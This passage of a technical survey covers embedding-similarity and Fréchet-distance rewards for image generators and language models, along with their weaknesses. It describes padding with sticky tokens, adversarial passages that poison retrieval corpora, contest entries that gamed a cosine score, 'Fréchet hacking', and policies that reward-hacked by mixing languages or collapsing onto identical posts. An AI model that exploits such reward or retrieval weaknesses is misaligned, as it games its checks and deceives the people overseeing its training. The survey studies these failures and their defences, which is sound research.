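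The damage was measured by padding the texts in standard tests by 10% of their length with either sticky or random tokens. The retrieval score of sentence-t5-base on a medical collection fell from 28.6 to 13.7 with sticky tokens, but only to 28.5 with random ones. Results for other encoders were less consistent. When instructor-base clustered biology preprints, sticky tokens lowered its score by 0.4 points and random tokens lowered it by 8.4. Over five encoders and six data sets, sticky tokens lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points more than random ones, but by only 0.8 points more when sentence-t5-base is excluded. Newer and larger encoders can also be affected. On a collection of arguments, the score of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, fell from 64.7 to 55.0 with sticky tokens and to 63.7 with random ones.

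For a density reward, the similarity value that padding pulls texts toward matters as much as how strongly it pulls them. A padded text has a cosine of about 0.8 with a typical text, the same as two unrelated texts. A text in the mean direction would have a higher cosine, about √0.8 ≈ 0.89, if texts are spread out as the tokens are. Under a reward for average similarity to reference data, padding would therefore raise an off-topic answer to a mediocre score and lower a good answer to the same level, so a policy would gain from it mainly on prompts where it was doing badly. A diversity reward could favor padding that lowers similarity, since padding one of two nearly identical sibling answers makes it look like a different answer.

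### Unrelated text that scores as relevant

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) deliberately built "semantic collisions", texts that are unrelated to a given input but that a model scores as similar to it. Most of the models they attacked read both texts together and output a score without comparing embeddings. One model, which picks the next line of a conversation from 20 candidates, did embed the conversation and the candidates separately. It ranked nonsense strings first in 99.8% of 1,000 conversations. Their average score was 23.8, compared with 17.1 for the correct reply, so a reward computed this way would have been higher for the nonsense.

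A collision matches only one input, but in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built passages to match many questions, which makes them hubs in the sense of the last section. They added one 50-token passage to a collection of 2.7 million, and Contriever, an encoder trained without labelled questions and answers, ranked it in the top 20 for 84% of questions not used to build it. The passages were incoherent but included a few relevant words, such as "bulls" and "rookie" for questions about basketball. Three encoders trained on labelled pairs were more resistant. The attack succeeded on at most 1% of questions with a single passage, and on 19% to 34% with fifty.

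Much of Contriever's weakness came from not normalizing its embeddings. It compares texts by dot product, which is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so a passage can score well by having a very long vector. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length, the attack success rate with fifty passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) also found dot-product encoders more vulnerable than those that use cosines. Normalizing embeddings before computing a reward prevents a policy from exploiting vector length. This matters for novelty bonuses too, because an output could otherwise be far from everything in memory just by having a long vector.

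### Which strings a fluency filter removes

The obvious defence is to reject text that doesn't read like language. A fluency filter does this by discarding text with high perplexity, meaning that a language model finds its words hard to predict. Such a filter would reject Zhong and colleagues' passages, because GPT-2, an old and small language model, separated them from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly.

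Song and colleagues tested the filter on three kinds of collision. The first was unrestricted nonsense. For the second, they favoured predictable words and filled part of the string with very common ones, which yielded gibberish trailing off into a long run of "to". The third they wrote with a language model, so that it read more or less naturally. They then set the filter strictly enough to catch 90% of each kind and counted how much genuine text it threw away. In the conversation task the results were:

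| Kind of collision | Ranked first | Genuine text lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted nonsense | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Nonsense with repeated common words | 92.9% | 76.5% |
| Natural-looking text | 86.0% | 93.8% |

As one would expect, the filter easily removes strings of the first kind but fails against the third. It also fails against the second kind, which is more surprising because any reader would reject those strings at a glance. The filter removes only unpredictable text, and repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so a run of common words lowers the perplexity of the whole string. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) also reports nonsensical documents that are hard to detect with perplexity measures.

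Padding with a sticky token probably belongs with the second kind, because each copy after the first few is easy to predict. A separate check for repetition would catch it. Fluent adversarial text has no such surface flaw, so detecting it requires a check for relevance.

### How current encoders fare

Most of these results concern encoders that developers have since replaced. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated the poisoning test in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, planting fifty passages for each of eight encoders, most of them built from large language models. On Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, the planted passages reached the top 20 for 95% of queries with Contriever, 21% with BGE-M3, 5% with Qwen3 and none with GTE. Most of the encoders were more vulnerable on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The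 rates there were 55% for BGE-M3, 44% for Linq and 11% for Qwen3, while GTE stayed at zero.

The best current encoders resist this attack far better than Contriever did. Nobody has explained why GTE does so well, because its developers have not published the details of its training. Size seems to help, at least in the Qwen3 family, where the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25% for the smallest encoder to 11% for the largest. Resistance to planted passages doesn't carry over to sticky tokens, however. A GTE encoder had 103 of them, the most of any encoder in Chen and colleagues' study.

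The width of the cone may also matter. On one of three data sets, encoders with a higher average cosine between documents were much easier to poison (correlation 0.91 across seven encoders). But the same researchers also trained a small Qwen3 encoder to spread out its embeddings, which cut the average cosine from 0.80 to 0.14. Its rankings were no more stable when queries were reworded, and they did not report whether it became harder to poison.

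Strings built for one encoder almost never work on another. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tried every pairing of their eight encoders, and the success rate was always below 1%. Song and colleagues' collisions did carry over between two systems trained from the same starting model, 77% of the time for the nonsense kind, but never from BERT to RoBERTa, a separately trained language model. This helps anyone who checks a policy with a held-out encoder. Sticky tokens are harder to catch this way because related encoders share them. "Lucrarea" is sticky in three encoders built on the language model T5, so a designer who used one of them for the reward and another for the check would probably miss padding made from it.

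### What a search needs

Song, Zhong, Li and their colleagues all had access to the encoder's internals and used gradients to find the word change that would raise the similarity most. A 2024 contest showed how much a search can achieve with scores alone, which are all a policy normally has.

In a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, entrants guessed the instruction a language model had followed when rewriting a text. According to one entrant's notes, *Business Understanding*, the score was the cubed cosine similarity between the sentence-t5-base embeddings of the guess and the true instruction. This is in effect a matching reward with one reference text per prompt, and about 2,000 people spent weeks optimizing against it.

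They soon found that they did not need to guess. The same entrant's *Solution Summary* records that one bland request to improve the text and alter its tone, submitted for every item, scored 0.63, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.86. Joining several guesses end to end also raised the score. payanotty (2024), in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, suggests that mean pooling explains this, because the embedding of joined texts is roughly the average of their separate embeddings. The average of several guesses usually lies closer to the mean direction than any single guess.

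The winner appended a string ending in repeated "lucrarea" to each guess and gained up to 0.05. According to payanotty, the winner knew that extra end-of-sequence markers raised similarity, but the official scoring program treated the marker as plain text. The winner therefore tried different strings until one had an embedding close to the marker's.

Another team used no gradients and, apparently, no odd tokens. *Prompt Recovery Challenge*, the team's own account, describes a program that made about 600 random variations of a string at a time, using only common whole words, and kept those with the highest average similarity to a set of sample instructions. The resulting strings were 50 or 60 words long, and the team submitted the same one for every item. They came 13th out of 2,175, so a policy that had collapsed onto one meaningless answer would have beaten more than 99% of the field.

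Unlike this kind of search, reinforcement learning depends on what the policy already produces, and a language model rarely produces strange tokens. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) put the probability of a related class of barely trained tokens at around one in ten million during reinforcement learning. None appeared in a sample of 16,384 tokens. A long training run would sample a few, but one copy would hardly move an embedding, so training would do little to make the policy produce more.

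A policy is more likely to mislead an embedding model with ordinary words. The sticky tokens of sentence-t5-base include "grains" and "photographed", which any language model writes occasionally. Cleaning up the tokenizer, a remedy Chen and colleagues propose, can't remove words that people need. Policies trained against reward models have also found gibberish that scores well, guided only by the scores.

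Text that misleads an embedding model may look ordinary. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval*, added stock phrases such as "How can I assist you today?" to a collection of past conversations and searched it with a Qwen3 encoder. When these phrases made up 5% of the collection, the ranking score fell from 0.36 to 0.22, and the highest-ranked phrase placed, on average, between first and second. Nobody had optimized the phrases to mislead the encoder. Adding a short task instruction before each query largely fixed the problem, and other encoders were much less affected. The researchers suspect, but could not confirm, that the encoder was trained on too much text written by chat models. A chat model in training already produces such phrases all the time, so reinforcement learning would have many examples to reinforce, and a fluency filter would not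 remove them.

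## Image generators trained to lower their Fréchet distance

Some of the clearest successes of density rewards come from image generation, even though a weak density reward should fail more easily with images than with text. This is because an image generator, unlike a text-writing policy, can make tiny adjustments to its output, and its training can often use gradients through the encoder.

The reward in these cases is a distance between two sets of pictures. Since 2017, researchers have ranked image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the embeddings of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Until 2026, they used it almost only to evaluate finished models, because training on it seemed impractical.

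### A comparison of means and spreads

The encoder behind FID is Inception-v3, an older image classifier that turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. Let μ_r and Σ_r be the mean and covariance matrix of the real photographs' embeddings, and μ_g and Σ_g those of the generated pictures. The Fréchet distance is

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Other encoders can replace Inception, and the result is then simply a Fréchet distance. If the embeddings had only one coordinate, the formula would reduce to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

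Negative Fréchet distance (−FD) is a matching reward that scores a whole set of outputs at once. This avoids a flaw of log density, which scores a policy that always outputs the centre of a Gaussian higher than a perfect imitation of the data. When the data follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the policy that always outputs the centre has a Fréchet distance of 768, because its outputs have the right mean but no spread, while the perfect imitation has a distance of 0.

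The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) depends only on the means and covariances of the real and generated images' embeddings. If the real data follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, a generator that outputs −1 half the time and +1 the other half has the right mean and variance, so its Fréchet distance is zero. In FID's 2,048-dimensional embedding space, 2,049 well-placed points can match any mean and covariance. A generator could in principle reach an FID of zero by repeating 2,049 pictures, if pictures with those embeddings exist. It could also reach zero by memorizing the training photographs.

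In an early example from chemistry, Renz and colleagues (2019) scored well on both Fréchet distance and novelty without a trained model. Chemists compute the Fréchet distance between generated and real molecules on the embeddings of ChemNet, a network that, according to *AC-ModNet*, learned to predict the biological activity of drugs. *Molecular Sets (MOSES)* defines novelty as the share of generated molecules that are absent from the training set. A model usually improves on one measure by getting worse on the other, as *Masked graph modeling for molecule generation* shows for several generators. Renz and colleagues' baseline, AddCarbon, inserts one carbon atom into each molecule it takes from the training set. The extra atom makes the molecule new by definition, and presumably it hardly moves the embedding.

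### Separating the population from the batch

Every term in the Fréchet distance is differentiable, so in principle a generator can train on it directly. But evaluators normally use 50,000 pictures to estimate the mean and covariance, and a training step handles perhaps 1,024. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,024 embeddings has zero variance in at least 1,025 of the 2,048 directions in embedding space, so even a perfect generator would seem to lack spread. Calculating gradients through 50,000 pictures at every step would take far too much computation.

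In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, got round this with a method they call FD-loss. It uses many pictures to estimate the distance but only the newest ones to calculate the gradient:

1. Take a generator that has already finished ordinary training, and fill a queue with the embeddings of, say, 50,000 of its pictures.
2. Generate 1,024 new pictures, add their embeddings to the queue and drop the oldest ones.
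3. Compute the distance between the whole queue and the real photographs, using a mean and covariance stored in advance for the photographs.
4. Treat the older embeddings as constants, and adjust the generator using only the gradient through the new pictures.

The generator receives no real photographs at this stage. Everything it learns about them comes through the stored mean and covariance.

A second version replaces the queue with a running average:

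μ_g ← β μ_g + (1 − β) μ_batch

It also keeps a running average of the products of coordinates, which gives the covariance. Yang and colleagues settled on β = 0.999.

The tests of these choices used pMF-B, a small one-step generator, which turns random noise into a picture in a single pass. Training on the current batch alone worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. Training with a queue of 50,000 instead lowered it to 0.89, and with the running average to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 gave 1.22, but the pictures then scored worse than before training on the average of six encoders.

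Yang and colleagues attribute the trouble with long queues to outdated embeddings, but age can't be the whole explanation. The running average that worked best, with β = 0.999, gives half its weight to batches more than 690 steps old, whereas a queue of 500,000 embeddings holds only the last 490 or so batches. The queue's sharp cutoff may also matter.

The largest version of the generator, pMF-H, reached an FID of 0.72. FD-loss also turned JiT-L, a multi-step generator, into a one-step generator. JiT-L normally takes 50 steps to make an image, and its FID was 292 when Yang and colleagues limited it to one. After FD-loss training on Inception embeddings, it scored 0.77 in a single step.

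### Scores better than those of real photographs

These tests use ImageNet, a photograph collection with a validation set separate from its training set. The validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 when measured against the training photographs, so a generator with an FID of 0.72 scores as more realistic than real photographs.

Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of picture grids and collected 2,929 votes on which grid looked better. In all three model families tested, voters preferred pictures from the generators trained with FD-loss to those from the original versions, so the training improved the pictures. But voters preferred real photographs to the output of the best of these generators.

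For a broader measure, the same researchers divide the generator's distance by that of real photographs:

ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

Real validation photographs score exactly 1 with any encoder, so scores can be compared across encoders even though the raw distances differ by orders of magnitude. The researchers average this ratio over six encoders. Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, DINOv2 and MAE learned from pictures without captions, and SigLIP and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. The table gives results for pMF-B after training on different encoders. None of these training runs used CLIP.

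| Encoders in the loss | FID | Six-encoder ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

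Training generators to lower their Fréchet distance in the feature space of DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP made their FID worse than it was before training. Yet Yang and colleagues found that these generators produced images with better object structure than those trained on Inception features. Choosing among the models by FID would therefore have meant picking one with worse object structure.

The six-encoder ratio makes every run look slightly better than it is, because it includes the encoders that the run trained on. The CLIP column avoids this problem, although SigLIP has some advantage there because it learned from similar data. The three-encoder combination ranks first in both columns. The Inception run improved the ratio on all five other encoders, but it cut the CLIP ratio by only 10%, compared with 76% for the Inception ratio.

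The generators showed no sign of collapsing onto a few pictures. Recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety a generator covers, rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for pMF-H with the three-encoder loss. Real validation photographs score 0.66.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately over-optimized Inception-based scores, using a learning rate 100 times their usual one. They optimized both FID and the Inception score, which is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the set covers many classes. Real photographs have an Inception score of 232, and the overtrained generator reached 660. Its FID also improved, from the original generator's 3.31 to 2.09. But its six-encoder ratio was 50.66, and its pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

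FID can also diverge from image quality when nobody is optimizing it. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Increasing the denoising steps from 15 to 50 raised the pictures' score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but made their FID worse.

To find out why, Lee and Kim split the distance by direction. The Fréchet distance is the lowest average squared distance over which one could move the points of one Gaussian to turn it into the other. If x is a real point and T(x) is its destination, the part of the distance along a direction w of length 1 is

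FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²]

The FID can be split into contributions from any 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, which add up to the total. At 50 denoising steps, a single direction contributed 24% of the FID, and it accounted for two thirds of the increase between 15 and 50 steps. Lee and Kim compared this direction with 24 photographic concepts and matched it mainly to simplicity of composition. Stable Diffusion tends to draw one clean subject, whereas COCO photographs are cluttered, and more denoising steps widened this difference. The dominant direction in DINOv2's embeddings had a similar meaning.

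A generator trained to lower this FID would get a large part of its reward for adding clutter. A better encoder would not remove the problem, because the reference photographs really are more cluttered than the generated pictures. A designer who wants clean pictures needs different reference photographs.

Training directly on FID also makes it less useful for comparing generators. In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) left the 0.72 out of their comparison because FD-loss optimizes the distance directly. They reported their own generator's FID of 1.19 alongside an average ratio of 7.10 on five encoders not used in its training. In another run, training on SigLIP, MAE and Inception cut this average from 11.23 to 6.13, but they noted that this was not an independent result because the average included all three encoders.

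### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) coined the term Fréchet hacking for cases where the Fréchet distance used in training keeps improving while the images, or the distances on other encoders, stay the same or get worse. The paper demonstrated this form of overoptimization in two ways.

The researchers first froze pMF-B, so that the generator could not improve, and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower its FID when added to every picture. The pattern they found cut the FID by almost a quarter, from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it covered the pictures with visible fine-grained artefacts and could not improve the objects in any of them. Inception's response to this noise raises the reward, which makes the noise worse than a blind direction.

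In the second demonstration, Gao, Zhou and colleagues followed an ordinary training run of JiT-B, a smaller relative of JiT-L, on Inception embeddings. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, near the middle of a standard run of about 125,000 steps, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. The full-length results of Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. After Inception-only training, their JiT-B had an FID of 0.76 but a six-encoder ratio of 22.48, worse than the 15.65 of the original model generating images in 50 steps.

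A higher CLIP distance does not prove that people would like the pictures less, because CLIP, like Inception, is insensitive to some differences between images. The noise experiment is more convincing, since anyone can see the artefacts. But both demonstrations used only Inception, and Yang and colleagues had already made the three-encoder loss their default.

Video generators face a similar risk. The usual distance for video relies on I3D, a network trained to recognize actions, and Ge and colleagues found in 2024 that this distance barely penalizes flicker between frames. Lee and Kim traced this to I3D's embedding space, where directions related to the appearance of single frames contribute more to a flickering video's distance than directions related to flicker do. With a newer encoder, VideoMAE-v2, the flicker-related directions contribute more. Removing flicker would therefore do little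 to improve the score of a generator trained on the I3D distance.

### An encoder that keeps changing

Frozen encoders have fixed blind directions, and a long training run gives the generator time to move along them. The remedy in *AdvFD* is to add an encoder that changes during training. It starts as a copy of Inception, and training alternates between two updates:

1. Freeze all the encoders. Adjust the generator to lower the usual FD-loss on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, plus a small multiple of the distance measured with the extra encoder.
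2. Freeze the generator. Adjust the extra encoder to increase the distance it gives between real and generated pictures. This update takes place after every second generator update.

Suppose the generator leaves faint noise in all its pictures, and the frozen encoders barely respond to it. The second update strengthens the noise's effect on the extra encoder's embeddings, because this separates generated pictures from real ones. Removing the noise then lowers the distance, so the next generator updates push the generator to remove it.

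This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator competes with a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. The second network usually gives each picture a single score, but here it produces embeddings, and the Fréchet formula stays the same.

The extra encoder has an easy way to cheat. If it multiplies all its embeddings by a number c, the means grow by a factor of c and the covariances by c², so

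FD(cz) = c² FD(z)

Making the embeddings ten times longer makes the distance a hundred times larger without revealing any new difference between the pictures.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues block this by whitening the embeddings with statistics from the real photographs:

z̄ = (Σ_r + εI)^(−½) (z − μ_r)

where I is the identity matrix. The real embeddings then have mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction. If the encoder multiplies everything by c, then μ_r and the square root of Σ_r grow by the same factor, and c cancels. The same holds for any shift or invertible linear change, apart from a rotation, which does not affect the distance. The small number ε, set to 0.001, prevents the division from exploding in directions where real photographs hardly vary. Ignoring ε, the distance becomes

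FD = ‖μ̄_g‖² + Σᵢ (sᵢ − 1)²

where μ̄_g is the mean of the whitened generated embeddings and the sᵢ are their standard deviations along the main axes of their spread. The encoder can now raise the distance only by moving the generated pictures' average, or by making their spread differ from that of the real ones. In practice the cancellation is approximate, because the whitening uses running averages that lag slightly behind the encoder.

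Whitening was essential. For JiT-B, FD-loss alone gave an FID of 1.00. Adding the extra encoder without whitening raised the FID to 10.69, and the embeddings grew by several orders of magnitude. Whitening only the frozen encoders did not help, because the unfrozen encoder could still be used to game the loss.

Even with whitening, the encoder can stretch some regions of the space and squeeze others. Le Lan and Dinh showed that this kind of nonlinear change can rearrange densities almost at will. The encoder needs some of this freedom to learn anything, but nothing limits it to differences that people can see. In practice, *AdvFD* relies on a pretrained starting point, a very low learning rate and a cap on the size of each update. The starting point matters a good deal, as the average ratio on three held-out encoders was 6.03 with a pretrained Inception and 7.63 with a randomly initialized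 one.

### How much the changing encoder helps

The three held-out encoders are ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. With the same frozen encoders in the loss, Gao, Zhou and colleagues got these average ratios:

| Generator | FD-loss | AdvFD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 8.45 | 6.03 | 29% |
| JiT-L | 5.46 | 3.20 | 41% |
| JiT-H | 4.44 | 2.93 | 34% |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 2.57 | 6% |
| pMF-H | 2.69 | 2.50 | 7% |

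FID also improved in all five cases. The gains were large for the JiT models, which FD-loss had converted from multi-step generators, and small for the pMF models, which worked in one step from the start. Conversion requires bigger changes, so it may leave more errors that the extra encoder can detect.

These averages depend heavily on CLIP, so a large drop has to come mostly from it. For JiT-H with FD-loss, Yang and colleagues report ratios of 0.86 on ConvNeXt, 2.10 on DINOv2 and 10.37 on CLIP. Of the three, CLIP is also the least independent of the loss, because the loss includes SigLIP, which was also trained on captions.

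Extra computation does not explain AdvFD's gains. When Gao, Zhou and colleagues trained JiT-B with plain FD-loss for as long as AdvFD takes, the held-out ratio got slightly worse, at 8.63, and the FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71. The rise in FID is odd because FID measures the distance on one of the three encoders in the loss. Hacking should have lowered it, so something else must also have gone wrong in the longer run.

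*AdvFD* also argues that a changing encoder is better than additional frozen ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the extra encoder was kept frozen, the FID was 1.62 and the held-out ratio 8.71, both worse than with FD-loss alone. But this encoder was a second copy of Inception, which was already in the loss. The test therefore shows that the copy needs to change to be useful, but it doesn't show what a different frozen encoder would have done. The results for pMF-B suggest that a different one could have helped, since adding SigLIP to Inception cut the CLIP ratio from 21.07 to 13.75, and adding MAE cut it to 9.81. Combining encoders is much like using an ensemble of reward models. *AdvFD* does not include a comparison with the obvious alternative, a fourth, unrelated encoder.

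Two other remedies did less well. A PatchGAN, a second network that judges small patches of a picture as real or fake, improved the FID to 0.90 but worsened the held-out ratio to 8.90. Guidance from a method called DMD achieved about 70% of AdvFD's improvement on the held-out encoders, but its FID was much worse, at 1.77.

*AdvFD* includes no human preference study, only sample pictures that look cleaner than those from FD-loss. Its experiments cover one data set at one resolution, with object classes instead of text prompts. On the held-out average, the best generator is still 2.5 times as far from the training photographs as real validation photographs are. The changing encoder still feeds into the same formula, so it can expose only differences that show up in a mean or a covariance. A difference that changes neither is not penalized until the encoder learns to convert it into one that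 changes the mean or covariance.

### Fréchet rewards with scores alone

The generators so far received gradients through the encoders. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, used reinforcement learning instead, so their generator received only scores. (A distance between distributions can also restrain a model that is training on some other reward, which is its role in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026).)

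A single score for 50,000 pictures would give almost no information about which pictures were good, so Li, Xu and colleagues keep a pool of 5,000 generated pictures. They replace 50 of them with new ones of the same classes and recompute the FID of the whole pool. The new pictures share the negative of this FID as their reward. Training makes the generator more likely to produce sets that lower the FID more than others in the same round. Every ten steps, the current generator refills the pool.

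After 450 steps, the FID of SiT, a diffusion model, had fallen 30%, from 8.30 to 5.77. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2, which was not part of the reward, fell nearly as much, by 28%, from 230 to 165, so there is little sign of hacking. Rewarding each picture separately with ImageReward raised the FID to 34.26, and the pictures lost their variety and took on strange rainbow patterns.

This is a success, but the test was fairly easy. SiT had a lot of room to improve without gaming the reward, since Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 2.12 for it with guidance. Training was also short, and finding an almost invisible noise pattern is much harder with scores alone than with gradients. The gains were also of limited practical use, because they appeared with the noisy sampling procedure used in training, but Li, Xu and colleagues found hardly any with the deterministic procedure that people normally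 use to generate pictures.

### Checking the pictures by using them

The most independent check of FD-loss comes from medicine. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scans to help train a second network to mark tumours on real scans. If FD-loss only produced invisible artefacts, the tumour marking should not improve. They measured the marking by its Dice score, which is 100% when the marked area exactly matches the true tumour and 0% when the two do not overlap.

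On two collections of liver scans, FD-loss raised or lowered the tumour score of artificial pictures depending on the encoder. On the first, the score was 46.9% without FD-loss, 52.3% with FD-loss on MedDINOv3, an encoder trained on abdominal scans, and 44.5% with FD-loss on Inception. On the second, the corresponding scores were 60.9%, 64.5% and 55.8%.

Medical training data did not guarantee a good encoder. A version of Inception trained on 1.35 million medical images gave 52.4% on the second collection, worse than ordinary Inception. Marshall and colleagues appear to have picked their encoders by these same tumour scores, which probably inflates the best results somewhat.

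They also tested each half of the formula separately on the first collection. Matching only the mean gave a tumour score of 27.3%, far below the result without FD-loss, and matching only the covariance gave 41.7%. Matching only the mean does not reward a generator for keeping its pictures varied, and tumours vary widely in size and shape.

The gains were smaller for brain scans. FD-loss raised the score for the actively growing part of the tumour from 65.0% to 66.9%. Rotating, flipping and distorting the real scans, without a generator, gave a higher score of 68.2%, but FD-loss placed the tumour's outline more accurately.

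## Language models rewarded for resembling reference text

Image generators trained on a Fréchet distance have to match a whole collection of photographs. Language models usually get more specific guidance, because their training data pair each prompt with a reference answer. The standard way to use these pairs is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in the reference answer given the tokens before it, but does not reward a good paraphrase.

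A matching reward can give that credit. The model writes its own answer y, a frozen encoder embeds both y and the reference answer y*, and the reward is their cosine similarity:

r(y) = φ(y) · φ(y*) / (‖φ(y)‖ ‖φ(y*)‖)

The Kaggle contestants who appended "lucrarea" to their guesses were optimizing the cube of this score. An answer gets the maximum of 1 only if its embedding points in exactly the same direction as the reference's, which is a reasonable target. Below that maximum, however, bland text or padding may score higher than a specific but wrong answer.

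### One reference answer per prompt

In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) compared the cosine reward with supervised fine-tuning on the same two collections of 100,000 example answers. They tested three base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. *Shaping Explanations*, also from 2025, applies the same kind of reward to written explanations.

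With a small encoder, the cosine reward beat supervised fine-tuning on 9 to 16 of 18 standard tests, depending on the model and the data. The largest model had the weakest result, 9 wins, which rose to 12 with a much larger encoder. On AlpacaEval, where a strong language model compares pairs of answers, the 7-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of comparisons after training on the reward, 21.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and 30.7% after both in turn.

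Some of the wins reflect damage done by supervised fine-tuning. On the MMLU exam, for example, the Llama model scored 65.4% before any of this training, 57.0% after supervised fine-tuning on one collection, and 65.0% after training on the reward. Training on the reward did better there because it preserved the model's knowledge. The AlpacaEval gains are harder to explain this way.

Wang and colleagues report no exploit. As a precaution, they subtracted 1 from the reward when an answer repeated a passage longer than 100 characters and longer than a tenth of the reference, but training was also stable without this penalty. Their small encoder, however, processed only the first 512 tokens of an answer, while the policy could generate up to 4,096. Everything after the cutoff was therefore a blind direction. Nonsense there would have neither lowered nor raised the reward, so training would not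 have favoured it.

### Teaching a model Tibetan

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used the cosine reward to improve the Tibetan of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples so that it could write passable Tibetan, then switched to reinforcement learning. The reward for an answer with cosine similarity s was

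R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

They set the threshold τ to a minimal level of adequacy that the model had reached after the first stage. On the translation task, the average similarity at that point was 0.56. With τ = 0.56, an answer with a similarity of 0.78 would receive a reward of 0.5.

The threshold is a useful defence against text that is moderately similar to everything. In sentence-t5-base, for example, sticky tokens pull similarities toward about 0.8, so a threshold slightly above that would remove most of the reward for padding. The rescaling matters less because the training algorithm compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. Stretching all the similarities therefore mainly changes their weight relative to any other rewards.

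The comparison is with supervised fine-tuning on all the data:

| Task and measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Cosine reward |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: similarity to reference | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Translation: Chinese reading test afterwards | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines: similarity to reference | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 51.2% |
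| Headlines: Chinese reading test afterwards | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, training on the reward produced better headlines, for which many wordings are acceptable, but worse translations. It preserved more of the model's Chinese ability in both cases. Surprisingly, supervised fine-tuning scored higher on similarity, the quantity that the reinforcement learning policy was trained to maximize. The reinforcement learning stage was short and used a low learning rate, so the policy ended well below the attainable reward and had few chances to overoptimize.

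Even so, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in one answer, which they describe as reward hacking. They had trained the encoder to give a Tibetan sentence and its Chinese translation similar embeddings, so they had deliberately made switching languages halfway a blind direction. The policy was also much better at Chinese. To fix this, they added a second reward based on a simple check of the characters, which gave 1 to an answer in one language and 0 to a mixture.

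The evidence that this was an exploit is weaker than it looks. The only reported run without the character check also included BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference. Its final similarity was 0.231, compared with 0.618 for the same combination with the check. An exploit should have raised the similarity, but 0.231 is far below the 0.56 at which training began. The run seems to have gone wrong in some other way, although the check clearly helped.

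### A small model that stopped varying its answers

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, describe a plainer failure. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to write posts about news articles for Bluesky, a social network. No single reference answer existed, so they compared each new post with a stock of past posts y′:

R(y) = max over y′ of [ cos(φ(y), φ(y′)) × w(y′) ]

The weight w(y′) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much attention the old post attracted compared with its author's usual posts. Since the maximum is over all past posts, imitating one popular post can earn a high reward even if that post was about something else.

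For about 80 steps, the model wrote varied posts. By step 100 the posts had become similar, and soon all eight posts for an article were identical, with only its title and a link. After Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for similarity between posts, the model began repeating phrases within each post. At another point, it printed its own instructions.

They explain the identical posts by how training uses rewards. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each post's reward, so eight identical posts all end up with zero and produce no gradient. That explains why the model kept writing identical posts but not why it started, because training does not move toward places where the gradient vanishes. Their more convincing explanation is that the penalties for echoing, repetition and similar faults could together exceed the positive rewards, which were usually between 0.1 and 0.8, so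 the safest post was one that attempted nothing. They later cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

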